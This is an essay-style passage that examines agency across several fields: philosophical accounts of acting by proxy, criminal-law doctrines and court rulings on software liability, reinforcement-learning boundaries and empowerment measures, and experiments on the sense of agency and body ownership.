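### Proxies

A person can sell her house by having someone else sign the contract, although she can't butter her bread by having someone else butter it. In *Proxy Agency*, Ludwig (2017) explains how acting through another agent is possible. A proxy is a separate agent whose act counts as done on behalf of another person or group, called the principal.

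Ludwig starts with activities, such as chess, that exist only because people intentionally follow certain rules. Two people who make legal chess moves only by accident are not playing chess. A piece of wood is the white king only because both players treat it as the white king. Ludwig calls this a status function. A status role, in his terms, is a status function that people assign to a person, who accepts it and has to use her own agency to perform it. Judges, employees and proxies all have status roles.

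Ludwig's main example is a company's spokesperson. The company appoints her and gives her a message, and her audience must understand this arrangement, since otherwise she would only be reading aloud. When she reads the message in the right setting, the company has made an announcement. The company's members help to cause the announcement by appointing her. Ludwig says that they also help to constitute it, because their authorization is part of what makes her words an announcement. He compares this with painting a wall blue, which is a way of colouring the wall rather than a cause of its being coloured.

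Proxies can have considerable freedom. If a man gives someone power of attorney over his investments, he counts as buying the shares she picks. Ludwig says the man is intentionally handling his investments through her but isn't intentionally buying those particular shares, which he may never have heard of. By contrast, when a court-appointed guardian buys shares in a child's name, the child doesn't buy anything, because she never authorized the guardian. Ludwig concludes that a guardian isn't a proxy.

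Garcia-Godinez (2026) builds on Ludwig's account in *Proxy Responsibility*. He argues that a proxy action consists of two events, the principal's authorization and the proxy's execution, and that the principal is the action's author as long as the proxy keeps within the authorization. On his account, people can authorize only what they are entitled to do themselves, so a man can't have an estate agent sell someone else's house. For the same reason, he says that if he ordered Brian to kill Scott, it would be loose talk to say that he had killed Scott by proxy. He argues that a mafia boss's authorization of a killing means nothing outside the gang, just as a player who buys a country in a board game doesn't own one when the game ends.

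This makes authorship quite independent of control. A gang leader who picks the victim, the weapon and the hour has far more control over a killing than most homeowners have over a sale. Yet on Garcia-Godinez's account, the homeowner is the author of the sale and the gang leader isn't the author of the killing. The difference makes sense because a sale changes who owns a house, and ownership depends on what people agree to recognize, so they can also agree to recognize an agent's signature as the homeowner's. A killing changes someone's body, and no agreement about who counts as the killer affects how it happened.

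The criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish, whom Ma quotes, held that a person can't be drunk and disorderly, marry or escape from prison through somebody else, because of what those words mean. Marriage is a doubtful example, since Montana allows some couples to marry with both absent and a proxy standing in for each. No similar law could let a prisoner escape by proxy, because the prisoner would still be in his cell.

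### The proxy's own share

Ma asks how much agency the person in the middle has. In an example of Anscombe's, a gardener pumps water into a house after somebody else has poisoned the supply. If he doesn't know about the poison, he pumps intentionally but doesn't poison anyone intentionally. Ma agrees with Anscombe that this is still true if he knows but doesn't care, because he only wants his pay. Ma therefore limits the gardener's agency to the pumping.

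Christine Korsgaard has suggested that consent shows whether one person is using another merely as a means. Ma sets this aside as a question for ethics, and argues that we can't tell from consent how much of an action is the proxy's own. A secretary may willingly work for her boss while aiming only at whatever he wants. For Ma, the depth of her agency depends on which of her capacities she uses. If he dictates every step, her agency is shallow, even if she does a great many things for him. It is deeper if he tells her what he wants and she works out how to get it.

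This distinguishes a clerk from a chief of staff well, but it fits the gardener badly. A man who knows that he is pumping poison into an occupied house is doing more than pumping, even if he makes no plans of his own. An English jury may find that someone intended a death if he knew that his actions were virtually certain to cause it, whether or not he wanted it. The man could also stop pumping, and this power to refuse matters more here than the ability to calculate. Nor is working out the means enough to make something a proxy. A satellite navigation device calculates a route for its owner, but it has no aims of its own, so she doesn't have to persuade it to cooperate.

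### Where judges draw the line

Criminal courts regularly decide whether a defendant acted at all, or acted through someone else. They use three doctrines, all of which depend partly on control.

Automatism is the defence that a person's body moved without his voluntary control. One night in 1987, Kenneth Parks got up from his sofa near Toronto, drove about 23 kilometres to his in-laws' home, killed his mother-in-law and badly injured his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station and said he thought he had killed people. Doctors testified that he had been sleepwalking, and the jury acquitted him. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in 1992.

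Parks must have steered round corners, so something in him was using feedback to correct the car's course. The jury's verdict makes sense only if that guidance wasn't his. Frankfurt left this problem open when he distinguished a person's guidance of her legs from the mechanism that widens her pupils. English judges have been stricter than the verdict on Parks might suggest. In *Attorney-General's Reference (No 2 of 1992)*, a lorry driver drifted along the hard shoulder of a motorway and hit a stationary van, killing two people. An expert said the monotony of the road had put him into a trance-like state. The Court of Appeal held that this couldn't be automatism, which requires a total destruction of voluntary control, because he was still steering to some extent.

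Under the doctrine of innocent agency, someone who gets a deceived or legally incapable person to carry out a crime counts as having committed it herself. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave his nurse a bottle of laudanum, a preparation of opium, and told her it was medicine. The nurse thought he didn't need it and put it on the mantelpiece. While she was out, her five-year-old child gave the baby a large dose, and he died. The judges upheld the mother's murder conviction, as if the child had been her instrument.

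The child was not much like an instrument, since he picked up the bottle and poured out the dose without anyone telling him to. The nurse was even less like one, since she considered the supposed instructions and decided not to follow them. The mother also didn't use the child as a means, which Kelley requires for control through something outside oneself, because she didn't know he would touch the bottle. She deserved her conviction, but the judges reached it by treating the child's action as hers, when it was no more hers than if he had taken the laudanum from a chemist's shelf.

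Judges usually do not attribute an adult's free and informed act to someone else. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), Simon Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and given it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and soon died. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter, but the House of Lords quashed the conviction. The Lords held that Kennedy had not administered the drug or caused it to be administered, because Bosque had made a free and informed decision to take it. They noted that the answer might have been different if Bosque had been a child or if Kennedy had deceived him.

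Someone who persuades a free adult to commit a crime can be guilty as an accessory. In English law, an accessory to murder gets the same mandatory life sentence as the killer. In *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, Blomberg (2023) argues that one person can also be fully morally blameworthy for what another freely does. He agrees with Joel Feinberg that guilt can't pass from one person to another, so the instigator's blame has to rest on her own attitudes and on what she did to bring the action about.

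German judges are more willing to say that a person committed a crime through someone who was also guilty of it. In 1994 the Federal Court of Justice ruled on three members of East Germany's National Defence Council, which had helped maintain the border regime under which guards shot people trying to escape. The court held that the three men had themselves committed the killings through the guards, even though the guards were criminally responsible too. On the same facts, a lower court had convicted the three men only of inciting or assisting the killings.

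### Software that acts for someone

Courts have mostly treated software as part of its user's equipment. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law on acting for others, says that a computer program can't be a principal or an agent and calls programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Garcia-Godinez similarly concludes that a dog isn't its owner's proxy, because nobody can authorize a dog to do anything, though the owner may have to pay for the damage it does.

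In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused his claim because it didn't give the discount after travel, as another page of its website stated. It argued that it wasn't liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

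Later that year, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California considered software that sorts job applications. Derek Mobley said that employers using Workday's system had turned him down for more than a hundred jobs, and that the system discriminated by race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin let him proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. If his allegations were true, the employers had handed Workday part of the job of choosing whom to reject, and its software did more than apply criteria they had set. Her ruling treated the company as the agent and didn't suggest that the software was one.

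A California law, AB 316, bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves against a claim for harm by saying that the system caused it autonomously. They can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm or that they couldn't have foreseen it. The governor signed the law in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, complaining that Perplexity's browser, which can shop on a customer's behalf, entered customers' accounts without Amazon's consent. Perplexity argued that software acting for a customer may access whatever the customer may access. In March 2026 a federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that a customer's permission was not the same as Amazon's, and an appeals court then temporarily suspended the order. Garcia-Godinez's rule that people can authorize only what they could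 do themselves doesn't settle the matter, because the customers were entitled to use their accounts. The companies disagreed about whether customers could pass that entitlement on to a program.

None of these rulings depended on whether the software acted. Air Canada would have owed Moffatt the same money if he had got the wrong answer from an employee, who certainly acts. AB 316 removes a defence but does not establish that the defence is false. A legislator who believed that AI systems were full agents could still vote for it because the systems have no money to pay compensation.

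Legal responsibility does not depend only on who acted. Until 1846, English law allowed the Crown to claim an object that had caused someone's death, such as a cart that ran a man over, without assuming that the object had aims. Employers pay for accidents that their drivers cause, largely because they profit from the driving and can insure against the risk. A person can also act without being criminally responsible. The age of criminal responsibility in England is ten, so an eight-year-old who throws a stone through a window commits no crime, even though he threw it.

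## Formal models of where the agent ends

Anyone who builds a mathematical model of an agent has to define the agent-environment boundary before calculating anything. This boundary separates the system that chooses from everything it acts on. A judge, by contrast, could hold Air Canada liable for its chatbot without deciding whether the chatbot was an agent.

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number that measures success at its task. At each step, the agent receives information about the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then returns a reward and a new state.

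In *Reinforcement Learning*, a standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018, chapter "Finite Markov Decision Processes") place anything the agent can't change arbitrarily outside the agent. A robot's motors, joints and sensors are therefore part of its environment, as are the muscles, skeleton and sense organs of a person or an animal. The boundary is "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge".

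The woman can't change her arm arbitrarily. She can't bend it backwards at the elbow, and if she has slept on it she may not be able to lift it at all. Under this rule, when she raises her arm, an agent somewhere inside her selects a signal and the arm goes up in that agent's environment. Formally, she controls her arm the same way she controls her drone, which is just further away. Another textbook chapter, *Agents and Environments*, describes a program that orders 12 rolls of paper but may not get them, because the shop could have run out. Similarly, an arm may not move as commanded.

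Sutton and Barto treat motors as part of the environment, which sounds like Socrates's conclusion that the body is something the self uses, but their reason is practical. A learning program has to discover what its actions lead to, including whether a motor sticks. If the motor is part of the environment, the same equations cover it and everything beyond it.

The equations of reinforcement learning don't require the boundary between agent and environment to be in any particular place. For a robot arm that must move quickly and smoothly, Sutton and Barto choose motor voltages as the actions. For a vat of bacteria, they choose target temperatures and stirring rates, which simpler controllers reach by running the heaters and motors. In an exercise about driving, they list muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, turning forces on the tyres, and choices of where to drive as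 possible actions. They ask students whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether it is "a free choice". They say elsewhere in the chapter that the boundary can move with the modeller's purpose.

The boundary between agent and environment can even fall within a mind. Sutton and Barto allow a state to be entirely mental, such as having just been surprised, and an action to be a choice of what to think about. The paralysed woman who turns her attention away from an old quarrel would then be an agent acting on an environment that includes her own thoughts. Since the environment in this sense can include parts of oneself, modelling a woman's arm as part of the environment is no evidence that she controls something other than herself when she raises it.

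### Is the choice of boundary arbitrary?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of prior choices about what to count. They treat four properties as essential to agency, largely following an earlier paper by Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on such a choice.

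The first property is individuality, which requires a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues mention Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, which may or may not count as part of him depending on what he is doing with it. They also rely on *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019), which discusses programs that learn to play video games from the picture on the screen. Such a program usually shrinks the picture before processing it. An engineer can treat the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent. The program does the same thing either way, but the value of the best possible play can change, because it depends on what the agent can see.

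Jiang illustrates the problem with an even simpler program. Two situations come up equally often, and the only action earns a reward of 1 in one and 0 in the other. The program always predicts 0.5. If the boundary lets the agent see which situation it is in, this prediction is wrong every time. If the difference between the situations is lost before it reaches the agent, the agent faces a single situation with a random reward that averages 0.5, and the same program's prediction is exactly right.

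A system with agency must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of that movement, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball doesn't seem to be the source of its fall. Abel and colleagues argue that whether we judge a system to be the source depends on which causes we include in our model, a point they take from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022).

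The third property, normativity, is having goals. But we can describe anything as having a goal. We could say that a broken thermostat stuck on one setting has the goal of giving that setting, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A modeller therefore needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. The last property, adaptivity, is adjusting one's behaviour in response to what happens. A program that always makes the same move in the same position seems adaptive if we count every change of move, but not if we count only changes in its rule for choosing moves.

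Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. The best objection is that dependence on a frame doesn't make all frames equally good. Speed depends on a frame too, but the road is the right frame for speeding laws because they exist to protect people on the road.

Some frames for agency can also be better than others. Someone who says that a working thermostat aims at 20 degrees can predict that the heating will come on when a window lets in cold air, but saying that a rock aims to act like a rock tells us nothing new about it. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible principle for choosing frames but leave open how to choose. Their argument shows that we have to choose a frame, but it doesn't show that the choice must be arbitrary. Some things also stay the same when the boundary moves. Jiang notes that a fixed way of playing still earns the same average reward, since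 anyone can measure it by running the program many times.

Gentry (2020), in *Extended Control Systems*, agrees with critics that anyone who claims the mind extends into objects must say what decides where it stops. Being connected isn't enough. On his account, an artefact becomes part of a person's control of a task if it processes information about the thing it controls, she expects certain results from it, and she has handed part of the task over to it. A camera's autofocus qualifies, but a tennis racket doesn't, because it processes no information. Readers who find this odd can dispute Gentry's criteria, which they couldn't do if the boundary were arbitrary.

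Abel and colleagues acknowledge that individuality might seem different from the other properties, because moving the boundary could just change which system we are talking about. This happens with the raised arm. A boundary around the woman's brain picks out a brain and one around her skin picks out an animal, but we can't determine which of them she is by choosing a frame.

### Measuring control in bits

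Once a modeller has chosen a boundary, she can ask how much the agent influences what lies beyond it. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes a measure of this influence that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow, as far as the agent can sense them. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another (*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, 2014). It is usually measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

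Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so an agent keeps all of it while standing still. Frankfurt's driver coasting downhill would have high empowerment. Unlike Dennett's definition of control, empowerment doesn't require the agent to want anything.

The amount of information an agent's actions carry depends on how often it takes each one, and empowerment uses the mixture of actions that gives the most. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) explains why with an agent that has 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent chose evenly among all 100, its actions would carry less than a tenth of a bit, because it would take the one action with a different effect only 1% of the time. But the agent has only two distinct effects to choose between, and if it produces each half the time, its actions carry one bit.

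Suppose the woman can will her finger to go up or down, and it always moves as she wills. If she wills each half the time, an observer who doesn't know what she willed has 1 bit of uncertainty about the finger, the same as for a coin toss. Once he knows what she willed, he has none. Her empowerment over the finger is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Now suppose that the finger obeys only 90% of the time and otherwise goes the wrong way. Someone who knows what she willed is still a little uncertain. The formula for the uncertainty, or entropy, of an event with probability p is

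H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

For p = 0.1, this gives about 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits. If she wills up and down equally often, the finger goes up half the time, so the uncertainty beforehand is still 1 bit. Her empowerment is 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits. No other mixture gives higher empowerment, because the uncertainty beforehand can't exceed 1 bit and the uncertainty afterwards is 0.47 bits whatever she wills.

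The calculation is the same if the finger is replaced by a servant who is told to open or shut a shutter, obeys 90% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. His employer also has about 0.53 bits of empowerment. If he always does the opposite, she has a full bit, because each order has a distinct result and she can get the shutter opened by ordering him to shut it. She has no empowerment over the shutter only if her orders make no difference, for instance because he ignores them and tosses a coin.

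The amount of control a person has over something doesn't tell us whether it is a limb, a tool or another agent. A finger and a servant can give her exactly the same amount of control, and a contrary servant can give her more than an unreliable finger does. In real life the amounts would differ, because a servant can cook dinner and a finger can respond faster. But those differences don't separate limbs from agents either, since a drone is a tool and can also do things a finger can't.

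The calculation leaves out a difference between the finger and the contrary servant. As *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) points out, it keeps the chance of each result given each action fixed while the mixture of actions varies. This is reasonable for a finger, which can't work out what its owner is doing. But if the servant is contrary because he wants to annoy his mistress, he may notice that she has started ordering the opposite of what she wants, and start to obey.

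*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) states that the single-agent formula for empowerment does not extend directly to several interacting agents. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures the empowerment of a person who shares her surroundings with a robot. The calculation treats the robot as part of her environment, taking its way of behaving as given and averaging over what it might do. It also lets her choose each action in response to what has happened so far, whereas the original measure fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. Allowing for feedback improves the measure of control, but the calculation still treats the robot the same way it would treat an unreliable finger.

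### Changing what an action does

Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, or way of choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. By this definition, a firm that sets its prices to make a profit is an agent, because it would set them differently if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may block a pipe as well as a plug does, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

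The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time, either because it doesn't slip and the cheese is on the right (0.75 × 0.9) or because it slips and the cheese is on the left (0.25 × 0.1). If the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips three quarters of the time, choosing right succeeds only 30% of the time. Once the mouse has learned this from repeated trials, it chooses left.

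The mouse's choice therefore depends on how the ice works. Its position on the floor also changes, but only because of that choice. The procedure separates these effects by changing one thing at a time and holding everything else fixed. It can also distinguish means from ends. If the experimenters make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way of getting the cheese.

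The procedure gives different results for the finger and the servant. Suppose that raising the woman's finger used to call a waiter but now sets off a fire alarm. When she learns this, she keeps it down. But if the experimenters hold her decisions fixed, the finger still goes up whenever the signal reaches it, regardless of the effect. The racket gives the same result as the finger. If the balls are made heavier, the player changes her stroke, but the racket responds to her hand as it did before.

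Suppose instead that someone reverses the latch on the shutter without telling the mistress, so that her orders stay the same. When the servant finds that pulling no longer opens it, he pushes. He passes the test even if he has never disobeyed an order, because he adjusts his movements to get the result she asked for. He may also stop obeying her if someone offers him money to keep the shutter closed. The contrary servant passes too, since he would have to change his movements to go on annoying her.

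#### Two agents or one?

Passing the test shows that the servant makes decisions, but not always that he is a separate agent. Kenton and colleagues discuss a person and a robot that share a single aim, where only the person knows exactly what she prefers and the robot has to work it out from what she does. Their procedure assigns all the decisions to one agent, a result they call incorrect and trace to their assumption that separate agents don't share an aim. The procedure would also count a perfectly devoted servant and his mistress as one agent, although people who share an aim, such as two parents who only want their baby to sleep, are still separate people.

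The opposite can happen inside a single machine. Some learning programs have a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring and an actor that uses those predictions to choose actions. The critic adjusts its predictions to match the actual rewards. The procedure finds two agents in a detailed model of such a program, but only one in a model that leaves out some of the variables. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. If a program can be one agent or two depending on how detailed the model is, finding a planning part and a moving part inside the woman wouldn't show that she is two agents.

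The choice of variables matters even more for the finger. Kenton and colleagues note that if a model leaves out a decision, the procedure labels that decision's immediate effects as decisions instead. If the model includes both the woman's willing and the finger's movement, the procedure labels the willing as the decision and the movement as its effect, but if the model includes only the movement, it labels the movement as the decision.

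Philosophers disagree about this choice. Descartes would include an act of will, whereas Davidson denied that a person who raises her arm must first do something else that makes it rise. The paper's advice on choosing variables is some help. Modellers should be able to measure and intervene on each variable, and no value of one variable should rule out a value of another. "She raises her finger" and "her finger goes up" break the second rule, because she can't raise her finger if it doesn't go up. "A signal leaves her brain" and "her finger goes up" satisfy both rules, since an anaesthetic can block the movement without blocking the signal. This gives scientists a good reason to treat the signal and the finger separately, but it doesn't show that the signal is part of the agent and the finger isn't.

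#### Reflexes

When the woman touches a hot pan, her arm jerks back. Suppose an even hotter surface is now behind her, and her elbow hits it whenever her arm jerks back. Her arm may still jerk back even after she has learned this. The reflex fails the test, which seems right, because she doesn't decide to pull her arm away.

But the verdict changes if we also consider where the reflex came from. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat a program that has finished learning the same way. By this reasoning, the woman's reflex together with its evolution could also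 count as an agent, since animals would probably have evolved a different reflex if pulling away from hot things had usually burned them more. Yet evolution doesn't make the jerk of her arm any more her own action.

Other reflexes adapt within a person's lifetime. When someone turns her head, a reflex turns her eyes the other way to keep her view steady. If she wears magnifying glasses, the old eye movements become too small, and the reflex grows stronger over hours and days. Given enough time, the reflex seems to pass the test, because it adjusts to a change in what its movements do. A tennis player's return of serve may do worse on the test over a short period, because she can change it over an afternoon's practice but not in the last instant before the ball arrives.

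The result therefore depends on how long the modeller allows for adaptation. The eye reflex passes the test only if given hours or days to adapt, and the reflex that pulls a hand from a hot pan may pass only if given many generations. Even when the eye reflex passes, it is hardly an agent, and the woman isn't deciding how far to turn her eyes. The test can identify something that adapts to the consequences of its movements, but it doesn't answer Buehler's question of when the activity of a part counts as the activity of the whole individual.

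## Experiments on control of limbs, tools and other people

A modeller can put an agent's boundary almost anywhere, but people usually feel sure which movements are their own. Psychologists study two experiences behind this certainty. The sense of agency is the experience of producing a movement or effect, and body ownership is the experience of a limb or body as one's own. When the woman raises her arm, she has both. If a nurse lifts it for her, she still feels that the arm is hers, but not that she is raising it.

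### Prediction or inference

The most widely used explanation of the sense of agency comes from research on how the brain controls movement. Signals from a moving hand take time to reach the brain. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* explains that a motor system that relied on these signals alone would respond slowly to its errors, so it seems to need predictions as well. The comparator model uses those predictions to explain the feeling of control. When the woman reaches for a cup, it involves these steps.

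1. She has a goal, which is to get her hand to the cup.
2. Her brain works out a command for the muscles.
3. A copy of the command, called the efference copy, goes to a forward model, a process in the brain that has learned what such commands usually lead to. It predicts how the reach will look and feel.
4. Her muscles contract, and signals about the actual movement come back from her eyes, skin and joints.
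5. Her brain compares these signals with the prediction. If they match, she feels that she made the movement. If they don't, the feeling weakens. The difference is called the prediction error.

Suppose the forward model predicts that her hand will move 20 centimetres in a third of a second. If it does, the prediction error is zero. If somebody jogs her elbow and her hand moves 26 centimetres, her command doesn't account for the last six.

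When someone looks from left to right, the image slides across her retina, but the room seems to stay still because her brain has allowed for the movement it commanded. If she gently presses the side of her eye with a finger, the image also slides, but the room seems to move because her brain sent no command to the eye muscles.

In the model, a correct prediction gives an error of zero, and it isn't obvious how that could produce a feeling of doing something. Perhaps people mostly notice their agency when something goes wrong. *The Forward Model* adds that prediction error can't by itself explain considered judgements about who did what, which also depend on context and beliefs.

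None of the five steps is specific to the body, either. A tennis player has learned how her motor commands move the head of her racket, so she could have a forward model of the racket as well as of her arm. In *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency*, Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often extend the model beyond the body, although experiments have given conflicting results on whether the brain uses efference copies to predict effects outside the body.

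The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed the main rival, the theory of apparent mental causation. He thought people infer that they did something when they think about it just before it happens (priority), the thought fits what happens (consistency), and nothing else seems to have caused it (exclusivity). If a woman at a pedestrian crossing thinks "now" and the lights change, her thought meets the first two conditions, but she doesn't feel that she changed the lights, because she knows they run on a timer. *The experience of agency* explains that the motor command plays only a minor part in Wegner's theory.

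Wegner's theory predicts that someone who has the right thought but sends no motor command may feel in control, whereas under the comparator model she has no reason to. *Schizotypy and the vicarious experience of agency* (Moore, Tang and Cioffi, 2020) describes a growing consensus that motor signals and outside cues both contribute to the sense of agency. *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, as its title suggests, disputes that prediction is the motor signal that matters and gives that role to goals. A beginner who expects to hit the ball into the net, and does, has predicted the result correctly but hasn't achieved her goal.

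### Rubber hands and wooden fingers

Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen reported the rubber hand illusion in 1998. Ten people each sat with their left arm behind a screen and looked at a life-sized rubber left hand on the table. The experimenters stroked the rubber hand and the hidden hand with paintbrushes at the same time. After ten minutes, the participants reported that they seemed to feel the brush they could see. Eight of the ten spoke of the rubber hand as if it belonged to them when describing the experience in their own words.

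A second experiment looked for evidence of the illusion in people's behaviour. After a longer session, people closed their eyes and slid their right index finger along a straight edge under the table until it seemed level with their left one. They stopped 23 millimetres closer to the rubber hand than before the session. For another group, the experimenters stroked the real and rubber hands out of time, and people's judgements shifted 13 millimetres away from the rubber hand. This group reported the illusion for 7% of the session, compared with 42% for the first group.

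Nobody moved the rubber hand, so these results are about ownership and not agency. Kalckert and Ehrsson (2012), in *Moving a rubber hand that feels like your own*, tested both in four experiments with a total of 104 people. Participants put their right hand in a box and looked at a wooden hand on top of it, which wore the same kind of glove as their own. A thin rod connected the two index fingers, so the wooden finger tapped when they tapped theirs. They then rated statements about ownership and agency from −3 (total disagreement) to +3 (total agreement). Kalckert and Ehrsson took an average rating of at least +1 to mean that people had the experience.

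In the first experiment, 20 people rated ownership at 1.63 and agency at 2.44 on average. When the experimenter detached the rod and moved the wooden finger about half a second late, the average ratings fell to −0.99 for ownership and 0.66 for agency. In the second experiment, another 20 people closed their eyes and pointed to where their hidden finger seemed to be. They pointed 1.7 centimetres closer to the wooden hand after the two fingers had moved together than before, but showed no such shift after the delayed movements.

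The third experiment, with 32 people, separated the two experiences. Sometimes the participant tapped, and sometimes she relaxed while the experimenter used the rod to move both fingers. The wooden hand pointed either the same way as her own or back towards her.

| Who moved the fingers | Direction of the wooden hand | Ownership | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Same as her own | 2.12 | 2.52 |
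| Participant | Reversed | −0.62 | 2.20 |
| Experimenter | Same as her own | 1.57 | −0.61 |
| Experimenter | Reversed | −0.91 | −1.50 |

When people moved the reversed hand, they felt that they controlled it but not that it was theirs, which is how most people would describe using a tool. When the experimenter moved a hand that pointed the right way, people felt that it was theirs but that they weren't moving it. So people can have either experience without the other. *Neural Substrates of Body Ownership and Agency during Voluntary Movement* reports the same pattern in a later experiment that tested every combination of movement, timing and position.

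Kalckert and Ehrsson also suggest that agency over one's own limb and agency over an outside object may involve different processes. That would be a real difference between arms and tools, but their evidence for it is weak. People who tapped gave higher agency ratings when the wooden hand pointed the right way, but the difference was only about a third of a point, and both averages were near the top of the scale. Agency ratings were also higher for that position when the experimenter made the movements and people denied being in control. Perhaps people agree more readily with any statement about a hand that looks right. In favor of their suggestion, agency and ownership ratings were correlated only when people moved a hand that pointed the right way.

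Charalampaki and colleagues tried to compare the two kinds of agency without relying on ratings of control. Forty people played a computer version of a game in which a ball on a rope swings round a pole to hit a target. They threw the ball with a real lever hidden under a cover. In each trial they threw twice, and the computer altered how they saw either the movement or the ball's path in one of the throws. They then chose the throw they had felt more control over and rated their confidence in that choice.

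On average, participants' confidence tracked their accuracy about equally well whether the computer altered the movement or the ball's path. However, people whose confidence tracked their accuracy well in one condition weren't especially likely to do so in the other. Electrical brain activity also differed between the conditions. Charalampaki and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a sign of distinct processes. But noisy scores from 40 people could also hide a correlation, and the analyses that found these differences were exploratory.

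### The dispute over suggestion

When two brushes stroke a participant's real hand and a rubber hand in time, she can probably guess what the experimenter hopes she will feel. Some people can produce vivid experiences in response to suggestion, as when hypnotised people feel that an arm has become heavy. *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia* reports that people who respond strongly to suggestion also tend to report a stronger rubber hand illusion. The paper describes this evidence as correlational and concludes only that suggestion may explain part of the illusion.

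The neuroscientist Henrik Ehrsson and his colleagues replied that the same data fit the usual explanation, in which the illusion comes mainly from the brain combining sight, touch and the sense of where the limbs are. Lush and Seth (2022) answer in *Reply to* that suggestion probably drives the reports at least in part. Both explanations can be partly true, because an easily influenced person may have a stronger illusion even if it begins with the matching brushstrokes.

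*Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures* argues that people may expect the illusion when the strokes match and not when they don't. The difference between the conditions could then come from their expectations, so stroking the hands out of time isn't a sufficient control. Measuring where people point doesn't remove the problem, because expectations could affect pointing too.

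In the experiment with the wooden hand, this criticism weakens participants' reports that the hand was part of them more than it weakens their agency ratings. The rod connected the fingers, so participants who said that they controlled the wooden finger were right, whatever they expected to feel, but nothing made the wooden hand part of them.

Controlling a hand doesn't seem to require a strong feeling of owning it. *Weakening the subjective sensation of own hand ownership does not interfere* describes an experiment that weakened people's feeling of owning their real hand. The researchers expected this to impair rapid finger movements, but it didn't.

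### Grabbers, thumbs and implants

Velleman's skilled player seems to stop operating her racket and simply hit the ball. Experimenters have looked for changes in the brain and in movement that might accompany this kind of skill. In 2009 Lucilla Cardinali and colleagues had people pick up objects with a 40-centimetre mechanical grabber, then put it down and reach for objects with their hand. After using the grabber, participants moved their hands at a lower top speed and took longer to get to that speed, as if their arms had become longer. When blindfolded, they also judged touches on the elbow and the middle fingertip to be further apart than before.

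People moved differently after they had put the grabber down, which suggests that practice had changed their brains' estimate of the arm. This result is harder to explain by suggestion than a questionnaire answer, because few participants would think of slowing their hands in just this way to please an experimenter. As with the racket, such a change isn't enough to make the tool part of the body.

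The Third Thumb is a robotic finger worn on the little-finger side of the right hand. *Intrinsic somatosensory feedback supports motor control and learning* explains that the wearer controls it with pressure sensors under her big toes. Pressing with one toe moves the thumb across the hand, and pressing with the other bends it. Each pressure always produces the same position, so she can partly tell where the thumb is from how hard she is pressing, much as a player can tell where her racket is from its pull on her hand.

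In 2021 Paulina Kieliba and colleagues trained 20 people to use an extra robotic thumb for five days, and another ten did the same training with a thumb that didn't move. The first group got better at tasks such as building a tower of blocks with one hand, and increasingly felt that the thumb was part of their body. Brain scans showed that the activity patterns for the fingers of the hand that wore it had become less distinct from one another.

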